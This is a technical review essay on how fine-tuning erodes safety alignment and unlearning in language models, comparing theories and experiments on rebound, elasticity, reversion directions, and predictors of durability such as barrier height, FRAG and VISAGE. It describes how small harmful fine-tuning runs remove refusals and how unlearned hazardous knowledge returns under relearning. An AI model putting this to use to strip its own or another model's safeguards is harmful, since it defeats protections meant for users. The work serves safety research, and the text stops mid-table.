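Take a model with a single weight, x. The base model sits at x = 0, the aligned model at x = D, and the fine-tuning loss is ½kx², which is lowest at the base model. This grants the argument everything it needs, since nothing blocks the way back and every gradient points home. The gradient is kx, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces x with (1 − ηk)x. The number of steps needed to come within a distance r of the base model is

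n = ln(D/r) / −ln(1 − ηk)

rounded up to a whole number. With r = 0.1, this gives:

| Starting distance | Learning rate × curvature | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 22 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 230 |

Under plain gradient descent, curvature affects the return time more than distance does. Starting ten times as far away only doubles the time, because the gradient is steeper further out. The first step covers a distance of 1 from x = 10, but only 0.1 from x = 1. Dividing the curvature by ten makes the return about ten times as long. If refusals fail once the model is halfway back, rather than at a fixed distance from the base, they fail after seven steps from any starting point.

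Most people, however, fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so the length of a step depends mainly on the learning rate and little on how steep the loss is. If every step moves the weights 0.05 straight toward the base model, getting within 0.1 of it takes 18 steps from a distance of 1 and 198 from a distance of 10. The number of steps grows roughly in proportion to distance, as the short-displacement argument assumes.

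That proportion holds only if successive steps point the same way. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) found that one stable direction accounted for 60% to 80% of the total displacement when transformers were trained from scratch with AdamW, although single-batch gradients barely aligned with it. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, distance could matter more in practice than the table suggests.

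### Short compared with what?

The distance that Chen and colleagues measured between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its base model can be considered short or long, depending on the comparison. The base model is much closer to the instruct model than the point at which random noise ruins refusals, but it is very far away compared with how far fine-tuning moves the model.

Even if all of the movement had pointed straight at the base model, Qi and colleagues' run on harmful examples would have covered less than 0.3% of the way back, and their Alpaca runs between 1% and 12%. Yet they needed only five steps on harmful examples to undo many of Llama-2-7B-chat's refusals. Fine-tuning evidently can undo refusals without retracing much of alignment's displacement. The relevant distance is from the aligned model to the nearest unsafe model that training can reach, which may be far from the base model.

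A model with two weights, x and y, shows how this can happen. Suppose it refuses harmful requests when its refusal score, x + 100y, is above 0.5. The base model is at (0, 0), and alignment moves it to (1, 0), perhaps because the change in x also makes its answers more helpful. Fine-tuning that shifts y by −0.01 returns the refusal score to zero, its value in the base model. This shift is a hundredth as long as the one alignment made, and it is at a right angle to the line back to the base model.

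Small updates can have wide effects outside safety too. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues call this "fine-tuning spillover". For a least-squares loss, they prove a lower bound on how much fine-tuning on a few examples must change unrelated behaviour. The bound depends on how much the directions in weight space that matter for the examples overlap with those that matter for the unrelated behaviour. If the overlap is large, keeping the update small does not protect that behaviour.

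### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of why further training would draw a model back towards its pretrained behaviour. The paper calls this tendency elasticity and derives it from the amounts of data in each stage of training rather than from distances between weights.

Their argument relies on the link between prediction and compression. A standard coding method can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p, so a token with probability one half takes about one bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes about ten. Lowering the next-token loss shortens the compressed text, so we can think of training as a search for a good compressor.

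Ji and colleagues treat a model as a single compressor for all its training data. They represent each dataset as a tree of possible answers, with a probability on each branch, and assume that a larger model can capture more levels of the tree. When a model trains on several datasets, the probability on each branch is the average over the datasets, weighted by their size, so a pretraining set that makes up 99.9% of the data gets 99.9% of the weight.

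They then add a small third dataset to represent later fine-tuning, and work out how compression of the other two changes. If the pretraining set is k times the size of the alignment set, compression of the alignment data changes k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, up to a constant factor. With a thousand times more pretraining data, a perturbation that hardly affects compression of the pretraining data would strongly affect compression of the alignment data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

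The theorem's main weakness is that it describes training on all the data together. Real fine-tuning happens after pretraining, and its gradients come only from the new examples. The pretraining text affects fine-tuning only through the weights it has already shaped, which the theorem doesn't model. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities in all of them follow a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution with the same parameters. Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as their main theoretical limitation.

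The direction of the predicted effect is in doubt too. Ji and colleagues define a normalised compression rate as a constant minus the relative length of the compressed text, so a higher value should mean better compression, but they interpret it as worse. In their theorem, this rate rises for both datasets as the amount of new data grows, which by their definition means that both compress better. The derivation for the pretraining data also drops a term of the same order as the one it keeps. The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim that further training worsens compression of the alignment data more than that of the pretraining data, and the case for elasticity depends on the experiments.

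Ji and colleagues tested for two effects. The first, resistance, is the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour. They fine-tuned three Llama base models for one pass over a dataset, saved a checkpoint after each third of it, and collected every checkpoint's answers to new prompts. They then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers, and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. These are the training losses between the first and third checkpoints, for safe answers from BeaverTails, a dataset of safe and unsafe conversations:

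| Model | Back, from third to first | Forward, from first to third |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2845 | 0.2883 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.2464 | 0.2606 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.2277 | 0.2709 |

The loss was lower when training back toward the earlier checkpoint than when training forward in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of checkpoints. The gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. But the two directions used different answers as targets, and the randomness in those answers sets a minimum for the loss. If the earlier checkpoints gave more predictable answers, the loss would be lower going back even without any pull toward the earlier checkpoint. Subtracting that minimum from each loss would make the comparison fair.

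The second effect, rebound, concerns aligned models directly. Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started out better, declined faster, and ended up worse than those trained on fewer. In all cases the decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the model having come close to its pretrained behaviour.

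Distance alone can explain a faster initial return. In the one-weight model, a weight that starts further from the base has a steeper gradient, so it moves back faster at first. But it never gets closer to the base than a weight that started nearer, because each step multiplies both distances by the same factor. If the better-aligned models did end up worse, longer training must have changed something besides their distance from the base.

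Rebound also grew with model size, from 0.5 to 7 billion weights in the Qwen family, and with the amount of pretraining, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens in checkpoints of the small model TinyLlama. Elasticity predicts both trends, but so does the simpler idea that larger and better-trained models learn anything new, including unsafe answers, from fewer examples. Ji and colleagues also reversed the film-review experiment, training first on negative reviews and then on positive ones. Rebound appeared again, so the effect isn't specific to desirable behaviour.

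### A pull that needs no pretraining data

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) extended these experiments by training base models on safe answers for different numbers of steps, then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the safe training had lasted. Misbehaviour was just as easy to reverse. After training on data that made the models broadly misaligned, a few steps on benign answers removed most of the misbehaviour.

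This result is hard to explain by distance. Longer safe training presumably moved the weights further, so the return should have taken longer. In the one-weight formula, though, return time depends on the logarithm of distance, and doubling the distance adds only about seven steps, so a modest difference could go unnoticed. The result fits poorly with a return time proportional to distance.

Huang and colleagues trace the rebound to the form of the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient on the model's output scores equals its predicted probabilities minus the target ones. Each step therefore lowers the scores of whatever the model currently tends to write, which they call the rebound force, and raises the scores of whatever the data contain, which they call the driving force. A strongly aligned model puts most of its probability on aligned answers, so the rebound force mainly lowers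 the scores of those answers.

The rebound force should also be stronger when the aligned answers are all alike. In the simplest version of the theory, it depends on the sum of the squared next-token probabilities among aligned answers. This sum is 1 if the model always opens its refusals with the same token, and 0.1 if ten opening tokens are equally likely.

To test this, Huang and colleagues made four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed template to a wide mix of styles. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B models at the same level of safety and found that those trained on narrower answers lost their safety faster when trained further on either unsafe data or Alpaca, which has little to do with safety. This suggests that the variety of the alignment data affects how long refusals last. However, they could not measure the two forces in models of this size, and they present the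 results only as consistent with the theory. The theory also assumes that training on one example affects others in a roughly stable way, which is plausible for short runs but uncertain for large-scale training.

### A reversion direction in activations

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, come closest to stating the short-displacement argument outright. They propose that large early training phases create dominant patterns of behaviour, that later phases such as alignment are "shallower displacements" from those patterns, and that further fine-tuning tends to pull the model back towards them. They looked for that pull in the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text.

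The reversion direction, defined from the model's training history, points back towards a reference for the earlier, dominant phase. When the model was fine-tuned on harmless data, the drift in its activations had a cosine similarity with this direction of 0.429 after one update and 0.647 by step 20. The share of the drift's squared length that lay along the reversion direction, which is the square of the cosine similarity, rose from 18% to 42%.

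In all 24 combinations of run and step tested, the similarity exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. This test is easy to pass, because fine-tuning seldom changes activations evenly in every direction. A comparison with the drift towards an unrelated model would be a stricter test.

Poppi and Lukas's intervention is stronger evidence. When they blocked movement along the reversion direction, harmfulness after fine-tuning was 8.5% instead of 19.0%, with little loss of performance on the new task. The direction therefore seems to help cause early reversion, at least in their setting. The similarity after 100 steps was also −0.211 instead of 0.648. Blocking movement alone should leave the similarity near zero, so the negative value means the activations ended up further from the reference than they started. Some of the improvement may have come from this extra push away rather than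 from preventing a return.

None of this tests whether the aligned and base models share a basin. Many different changes to the weights can produce the same shift in activations, so the activations can drift back towards their earlier values without the weights doing the same. Poppi and Lukas don't claim that they observe the dominant pattern directly, or that their direction is the only one relevant to safety.

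In their study of which training examples damage safety, Bach and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning pulls an aligned model's weights back toward its base model. Using a Qwen2.5 and a Llama 3.1 model, they compared the direction from the aligned model to the base model with the gradients of 500 Dolly examples. Across all the weights, the cosine similarity was about 0.006. That is far above chance for two directions in billions of dimensions, but it means that less than one part in 25,000 of the gradient's squared length lies along the direction to the base model.

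Bach and colleagues then kept only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most within one component of the last layer. For the Qwen model's attention values, the similarity rose to 0.119 for examples with large gradients and to 0.104 for those with moderate ones. In the middle layers, the similarity stayed close to zero. They interpret this as preliminary support for elasticity.

The sign of the similarity seems to contradict them. Their formula uses the gradient, and gradient descent steps the opposite way, so a positive similarity as written means that training on those examples moves these weights slightly away from the base model. The Llama model gave both positive and negative values. The most direct test of a pull toward the base model therefore found a very weak relationship, probably in the wrong direction for the Qwen model.

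### Sharp directions and the quartic law

Springer and colleagues explain fast reversion by arguing that curvature steers training into the few directions on which safety depends. This explanation doesn't require any pull towards the base model. They measure lost alignment as the fall in the average log-probability of ideal answers, such as refusals. Their central result is that this fall grows with the fourth power of training time.

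The derivation starts with how much damage a movement does. They assume that the aligned model, θ*, gives the ideal answers exactly the right probabilities. It then sits at an optimum, where the slope is zero, and a small movement Δθ costs

Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

The Fisher information matrix F measures how quickly the model's output probabilities change as the weights move in each direction. If a few directions account for nearly all of F, only movement along those directions matters, and doubling it quadruples the loss of alignment.

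The next step is to find how fast training moves in those directions. Springer and colleagues treat gradient descent as continuous downhill motion. After a short time t, the displacement is

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

where g is the initial gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is its matrix of second derivatives. They assume that g is nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions, so the first term contributes almost nothing there. The second term still can, because Hg describes how the gradient turns as the model moves. Drift in the sensitive directions then grows as t². Since the damage grows as the square of that drift, it grows as t⁴. If γ measures the strength of the turning, weighted by F, the leading term is γ²t⁴/8.

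In a made-up example with two weights, x and y, the fine-tuning loss is −x − 0.1xy, the lost alignment is 50y², and the aligned model starts at (0, 0). Training first moves the model along x, which loses no alignment. But as x grows, the fine-tuning loss develops a slope in y, and y increases as about 0.05t², where t is training time. Lost alignment is about 0.125 at t = 1 and 2.0 at t = 2, so doubling the time multiplies it by sixteen. If the initial gradient had pointed partly along y, y would have grown in proportion to t and lost alignment in proportion to t², so doubling the time would have multiplied the loss of alignment by only four.

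The proof has a gap at the short times it is meant to cover. Its estimate of the damage has an error of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small (0.001 versus 0.0001 at t = 0.1). The lower bound can therefore be negative, in which case it does not guarantee any damage. The fourth power still appears if the error terms are small, as in the two-weight example, but Springer and colleagues have not shown that it must appear whenever their conditions hold. Their analysis also covers plain gradient descent rather than Adam.

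Their experiments test parts of the theory, but not how damage grows over time. They estimated F for each weight matrix from the gradients on 100 safe answers, compressed to 4,096 dimensions, and found that a few directions dominated. This is partly automatic. An estimate built from 100 gradients can have curvature in at most 100 directions, so only the decline in curvature within those 100 is evidence about the model.

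Next, they scored each fine-tuning update by how strongly it overlapped with the sensitive directions. A language model rated the harmfulness of the resulting models' answers from 1 to 5:

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, all weights | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
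| School mathematics, 100 examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen for harmful effect | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When training updated all the weights, the overlap score mostly separated the harmful datasets and the bad advice from the benign datasets. It did not clearly distinguish the Alpaca examples chosen for their harmful effect, and the mathematics examples scored as benign even though training on them raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness. Two of the LoRA runs on Llama left harmfulness essentially unchanged, although Springer and colleagues describe degradation as unavoidable under their conditions.

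### Slow start or early drift

The quartic law predicts a slow start, since t⁴ stays close to zero at first and then climbs steeply. But in the activations, Poppi and Lukas found that the cosine similarity between the drift and their reversion direction started at 0.429 and rose by half between the first and twentieth updates. If movement along that direction had grown as t² while the total drift grew as t, the similarity would have started near zero and risen about twentyfold. A substantial part of the drift therefore seems to have been in the reversion direction from the start.

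This doesn't refute Springer and colleagues, because their sensitive directions are in the weights and may not correspond to the reversion direction. Cao and colleagues' measurements of compliance are more relevant. Where refusals weakened, about two fifths of the rise in compliance typically came in the first eighth of training. If damage had grown as the fourth power of training time throughout the run, only 1/4,096 of it would have occurred by then. If those runs had a quartic phase, it must have ended early.

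A slow start followed by a sudden collapse wouldn't confirm the law either. In Huang and colleagues' theory, the probability p of an aligned answer changes at a rate that includes the factor p(1 − p). A model that refuses with probability 0.99 therefore responds about 25 times more slowly to the same push than a model at 0.5, even if curvature has no effect. A pass-or-fail score can also hide an early decline.

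A better test would record the log-probability of refusals and the movement in the sensitive directions at every step for the first few dozen steps. The movement, plotted on logarithmic axes, would have a slope of about 2 under the quartic law, and of about 1 if the first gradient already pointed into those directions.

### Where a reverted model ends up

The distances rule out a full return to the base weights in Chen and colleagues' runs. Ponkshe and colleagues looked at direction instead, measuring how much of a harmful fine-tuning update lay in the directions that alignment had changed most. Keeping a given share of the alignment directions kept about the same share of the update's squared length, as with random directions. If harmful fine-tuning had simply reversed alignment's changes to the weights, most of the update's length would have fallen in the top alignment directions.

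They also compared the main directions of three updates: training on mathematics, training on harmful examples, and alignment in reverse. Every pair overlapped more than expected by chance, but the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped more than harmful training and reversed alignment did. The comparison ignores whether an update moves forwards or backwards along a direction, so it can't rule out a partial return. Yang and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning moves nearly perpendicular to the line to the base model. Together, these results make a return along the same path unlikely.

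Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, in activations as well as weights. Activations for harmful prompts from two datasets sometimes had less in common with each other than with activations for mathematics problems. This conclusion seems to conflict with the results of Poppi and Lukas, who blocked one direction with little loss in task performance. But they blocked it during training, when a model may find another way to learn the task. Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions from a finished update, which also deleted whatever the model had learned along them.

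Outputs tell a more mixed story than weights. After fine-tuning on different selections of Dolly examples, Bach and colleagues also measured how far the outputs diverged from those of the base and aligned models:

| Model | Examples | Divergence from base | Divergence from aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Large gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Moderate gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
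| Llama-3.1-8B | Large gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Moderate gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on examples with large gradients left both models' outputs closer to the base model's than training on examples with moderate gradients did, but the Llama model remained much closer to its aligned version than to its base. The shift may also have more to do with format than with safety. In an audit of Dolly, Bach and colleagues found that the answers with large gradients averaged 11.5 tokens, against 54.6 for moderate gradients. Training on short answers could make a chat model that usually gives long ones resemble its base model without restoring any of the base model's other behavior.

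Huang and colleagues found a lasting difference between reverted models and models that had never been aligned. They trained models on safe answers for varying lengths of time, then on unsafe answers to reverse the effect. They picked checkpoints whose safety scores were close to the original baseline and trained them on safe answers again. The models that had more safe training the first time became safe faster the second time. If they had all returned to the same starting weights, their histories should have made no difference. The researchers found the same pattern with film-review sentiment.

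The trace can also make a model less safe. When Huang and colleagues misaligned models, repaired them with benign data, and then exposed them to the misaligned data again, a longer first exposure made the misbehaviour return faster, sometimes within a few steps. They therefore warn against auditing alignment by behaviour alone, since two models can score the same on a safety test and respond very differently to further training.

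## Whether barrier height predicts how long alignment lasts

*DANGERLENS* (2026) compared two copies of a base model. One received safety training directly, and the other was trained on harmful examples before receiving the same safety training. The two aligned models behaved almost identically at first, but the copy trained on harmful examples was more susceptible to losing its alignment early in further training, at all three model sizes tested.

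To predict how long alignment lasts, a measure has to be computable before any further training and has to rank models correctly by how durable their alignment is. It should also predict better than simpler measures, such as the distance between the two checkpoints. It must not rate a broken model's alignment as durable just because the model produces only gibberish and so gives no harmful answers.

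The height of the loss barrier between the base and aligned models meets the first requirement. A search of preprints found no study that correlates this height with how long a language model's alignment takes to revert, so it is unknown whether the height meets the other requirements. The closest evidence comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen examples without retraining it from scratch.

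### Forgotten images that come back

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test, on image classifiers, in *From Dormant to Deleted*. They trained a ResNet-18 (about 11 million weights) on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They then used various unlearning methods to make it forget 500 of its 5,000 training pictures of aeroplanes.

They chose unusual aeroplanes because a network can recognise a typical one whether or not it trained on that picture. For comparison, they also trained a network from scratch without the 500 pictures. It classified slightly under half of them correctly, which is the accuracy to expect from a network that never trained on them.

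Several methods seemed to work, reducing accuracy on the forgotten pictures to around 50%. The researchers then trained each network for ten more passes over only the retained pictures. For three of the methods (SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and Random Relabeling), accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. It didn't rise for the network trained from scratch, so the retained pictures alone don't teach a network to classify the forgotten ones. The unlearned networks must still have held information about the forgotten pictures in their weights.

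A common test of the outputs did not distinguish SCRUB, which recovered the forgotten pictures, from the network trained from scratch, which didn't. The test uses a network's losses to predict whether a picture was in the training data. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the network trained from scratch, compared with 50% for guessing.

The straight line back to the original network was more informative. A barrier separated the original from the network trained from scratch, even though both started from the same random weights. Two methods that keep training on the retained pictures while shrinking the weights gave some resistance to relearning, and they also produced a barrier. SCRUB gave almost no resistance and produced no barrier.

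Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that both linear mode connectivity and L2 distance can predict resistance. Their evidence for connectivity is a set of accuracy curves. They don't report a barrier height for every method or a correlation between height and recovery. The network trained from scratch is also weak evidence that the barrier causes resistance, because it never learned the missing pictures and so had nothing to recover, with or without a barrier between it and the original.

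### Building a barrier on purpose

If a barrier itself protects a model, then creating one should make the model more resistant. Siddiqui and colleagues tested this with connectivity-based fine-tuning, the method that Lubana and colleagues had designed to remove shortcuts. It lowers the loss on retained pictures while raising the loss halfway back to the original network. In simplified form, training minimises

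L_retain(θ) − 0.001 × L_all(½(θ₀ + θ))

where θ₀ is the original network, θ the one in training, and L_all the loss on retained and forgotten pictures together. The second term rewards a high loss at the midpoint, and the researchers switched it off once that loss passed 50.

They compared it with two methods that instead increase distance from the original network. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retained pictures. Weight Dist Reg adds a loss term that rewards this distance.

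Connectivity-based fine-tuning produced a larger barrier than other methods, but the resulting model resisted relearning less than those trained with either distance method. Its L2 distance from the original model was also fairly small, so Siddiqui and colleagues judged distance the more reliable sign of resistance. This is the most direct evidence against using barrier height to rank models, because the training targeted the barrier and still didn't produce the most resistant model.

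However, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which deliberately creates a barrier, resisted relearning well on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. It also made CIFAR-10 networks already treated with SCRUB or Circuit Breakers substantially more resistant. A barrier may help in some settings, or the method may help by changing something else about the network.

Increasing the distance didn't always work either. On ResNet-34, which has almost twice as many weights, Weight Dist Reg became susceptible to relearning when the researchers reused its ResNet-18 settings. They report distances only for ResNet-18, so the method may not have moved the larger network far enough.

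The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. The table compares Weight Distortion with Catastrophic Forgetting, one of the two methods that shrink the weights. The last two columns give accuracy after more training on only the retained pictures.

| Method | Passes of unlearning | Forgotten pictures, before | Forgotten pictures, after | New pictures, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
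| Catastrophic Forgetting | 1 | 100% | 99.99% | 93.7% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| Catastrophic Forgetting | 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 92.8% |
| Weight Distortion | 1 | 43.5% | 61.1% | 90.1% |
| Weight Distortion | 100 | 45.8% | 58.6% | 89.6% |

After 100 passes, the Weight Distortion model had recovered less of what it had forgotten, but it was also about three points worse on new pictures. Part of its apparent resistance may therefore be general damage, which a useful predictor should not count as durability.

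### Which weights moved, and how far

Distance was a poor predictor for language models. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) made Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights forget parts of TOFU, a set of questions about invented people. They then trained the models for one more pass on retained text, forgotten text or both.

They measured recovery by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must see before it can complete the rest word for word. A score of 1 means the question alone is enough, and a score near 0 means the model needs almost the whole answer.

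Their proposed predictor is the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap, or FRAG. It compares the unlearning update with two estimates of how much each weight matters. For a weight W_ij, which multiplies input j of a layer, the estimates are

F_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^f / x_j^r  and  R_ij = |W_ij| · x_j^r / x_j^f

where x_j^f and x_j^r measure how strongly that input is active on forgotten and retained text. (A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) F is large for weights that matter mainly for forgotten text, and R for those that matter mainly for retained text. If D contains the square of every weight's change, the score is

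FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

For example, suppose a layer has two weights of size 1. The first weight's input is four times as active on forgotten text as on retained text, and the second's is four times as active on retained text as on forgotten text. Changing the first weight by 1 and leaving the second alone gives a FRAG of about 0.94. Changing both by 10 gives a FRAG of zero, although the weights have moved 14 times as far.

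The score is based on the fact that the gradient for a weight includes its input's activation as a factor. If an input is inactive on retained text, training on that text doesn't change its weight, so any change unlearning made to that weight remains. This argument is weaker when the new training data include text the model was meant to forget, because that text activates the input again.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compared FRAG with L2 distance on 30 checkpoints, after excluding models that unlearning had ruined. The table gives rank correlations with recovery after training on both kinds of text. A perfect predictor would score −1, because higher values would always mean less recovery. Since the researchers had also designed an unlearning method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), around the same idea, they repeated the calculation without its six checkpoints.

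| Models | Distance, all | Distance, without FRP | FRAG, all | FRAG, without FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −0.56 | −0.36 | −0.92 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion weights | −0.17 | +0.13 | −0.72 | −0.71 |
| Both | −0.36 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.74 |

When FRP was excluded, distance had almost no relationship with recovery, and among the larger models the correlation ran opposite to the expected direction. A comparison of two pruning methods, which set chosen weights to zero, also suggests that distance alone is a poor predictor of recovery. At a distance of about 120 from the original model, extraction strength rose by 0.144 after Selective Pruning but by only 0.049 after FRP. This comparison is imperfect because the FRP model was also less capable, with a general score of 0.37 against 0.50 for the Selective Pruning model.

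Random noise shows most clearly why distance is a weak measure of robustness. In a 14B Qwen2.5 model, noise moved the weights about as far as FRP did (404 against 443). After further training on retained data, accuracy on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge had fallen by 2.7 points in the noisy model and 1.2 points in the FRP model. Noise had originally lowered accuracy only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so the noisy model had forgotten almost nothing that training could restore, even though it looks robust by either distance or recovery. The FRAG scores, in hundredths, were 0.39 for the noisy model and 9.20 for the FRP model.

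The evidence for FRAG itself is weaker than the published correlations suggest. The paper also lists the distance, score and recovery of individual checkpoints. With FRP excluded, these values reproduce the published correlations for distance at both model sizes, but they give about −0.33 and −0.31 for FRAG instead of the published −0.85 and −0.71. Several of the printed scores are tied after rounding, but breaking the ties in FRAG's favour would give only −0.42 and −0.36. On the printed values, FRAG does no better than distance for the smaller models.

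The result also depends heavily on the formula. When the researchers replaced the activations in F and R with a standard measure based on squared gradients, the correlation for the 15 smaller models changed from −0.92 to +0.57. With so few checkpoints, a formula can produce a strong correlation partly by chance.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that FRAG mostly separates selective edits from "dense" ones, which change nearly every weight a little. It ranks dense edits only coarsely. Alignment training usually makes dense edits, so this limitation would matter for aligned models.

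Computing the score takes 25 seconds for a model with 1 billion weights, while the shortest relearning run takes about 30 minutes. But half an hour is a short wait before a release, so a predictor has to be quite accurate to be worth using instead of the relearning run, at least for small models.

### A barrier that is almost always zero

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues also measured the barrier between the original language model and each unlearned version. It was 0.000 for 42 of the 46 checkpoints. Only the four made by Selective Pruning had barriers, which ranged from 0.076 to 0.387.

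Barrier height is zero for nearly every model, so it can't rank them by how long their alignment lasts. The smaller models with no barrier differed widely in how well they resisted further training on both kinds of text. Extraction strength rose by as little as 0.035 for one FRP model and by as much as 0.644 for one model made with RMU, a method that alters internal representations.

The same problem probably affects aligned models. Wang found no rise in ordinary text loss towards the base model on four of the lines from instruct models, so barrier height in that loss could not have ranked those four either. Barriers might still distinguish models with much longer training, such as the Qwen2.5 descendants trained on code and mathematics.

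Any ranking also depends on what the further training contains and how long it lasts. After unlearning the largest TOFU set, the RMU model with 3 billion weights had an extraction strength of 0.034. One pass over retained text raised it only to 0.058, but one pass over both retained and forgotten text raised it to 0.810. A predictor fitted to training on retained text alone would have rated this model as durable.

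After enough training on both kinds of text, most of what each method had removed came back. These results are extraction strengths for models with 1 billion weights, including one never trained on the forgotten text. NPO trains the model against its old answers.

| Passes of further training | Never trained on it | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |
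| 3 | 0.097 | 0.792 | 0.255 | 0.203 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.936 | 0.404 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 | 0.752 |

Before further training, RMU had the lowest score of the three methods. From the first pass onwards, it had the highest and FRP the lowest, though the gap between NPO and FRP was small. Ranking the models by their initial behaviour would therefore have put the least durable one first.

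Theory doesn't single out the barrier either. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure resistance as the total excess error a model accumulates while relearning forgotten data. For gradient descent on a convex loss, they prove that this total is at most

(λ_max / λ_min) × [L(θ) − L(θ*)]

where L is the loss on the forgotten data, θ the unlearned model and θ* the best model for those data. λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss at θ. Neither distance nor a barrier appears in the bound. A convex loss can't have a barrier in the sense of B_lin, though, because it never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The theorem therefore can't test whether barriers matter in a real network. It also gives a ceiling on the delay, and a model with a high ceiling can still relearn quickly.

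### Paths between unlearned models

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) studied barriers in unlearning, mostly between two unlearned versions of the same model. It measured each barrier from the worse endpoint, so a difference between the endpoints doesn't count as a barrier.

These barriers were higher when the material to be forgotten was harder to remove. The largest rise was 18.5 on a set of examples that earlier work had classed as hard, and 10.3 on an easy set. Barriers were lower in larger models and when the models had more to forget. For the smallest forget set, the largest rise was 18.1 in a model with 1 billion weights and 7.5 in one with 8 billion. But the smoother paths tended to join models that had unlearned badly, so a low barrier between two unlearned models can mean that neither changed much.

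They also interpolated from the original model to the unlearned one. Behaviour stayed close to the original's for much of the way, then changed sharply over a narrow stretch. The model stopped reciting the forgotten text before it lost the knowledge in it. If the effects of alignment also appear at different points, counting refused requests could miss much of the change between a base model and its aligned version.

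Their relearning experiment seems at first to reverse the expected relationship. They found a curved path between two models that had unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, then averaged the weights of those two models and three others from along the path. When they trained the averaged model further on Wikipedia text, it kept its unlearning much better than an ordinary unlearned model did. They attribute this to a smoother loss around the averaged model.

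Here resistance to relearning accompanied a smooth path rather than a barrier. This doesn't conflict with the image experiment, because this path joined unlearned models to each other, while the barriers in that experiment separated unlearned models from their original. The average also started with slightly better unlearning, answering 21.5% of the hazardous questions correctly against 24.1%. Cheng and Amiri did not correlate barrier height with relearning for either kind of path.

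### VISAGE, a predictor for aligned models

VISAGE, the average safety margin that Peng and colleagues compute from random steps, does apply to refusals. In one dimension, they define it as

VISAGE = average over α of [100 − S(α)], counting only points where S(α) < 100

S(α) is the attack success rate after a random step of relative size α, with α drawn uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5. The result is averaged over three random directions, which gave close to the same average as eight in the paper's check.

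Taken literally, the condition in the formula excludes points of complete failure from the average, so models with basins of very different widths can get the same score. Suppose one model refuses everything up to α = 0.1 in either direction, another refuses everything up to 0.4, and each complies with everything beyond its limit. Both score 100, whereas counting the excluded points as zero would give 20 and 80. Peng and colleagues describe the score as the average depth of the basin and suggest width as a separate measure for future work, but width seems more relevant to how far a model can move before it becomes unsafe.

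They scored four models but fine-tuned only two of them to test the prediction. The table gives attack success rates on all 520 AdvBench requests.

| Harmful training examples | Llama-2-7B-chat, VISAGE 85.32 | Vicuna-7B-v1.5, VISAGE 73.26 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.5% |
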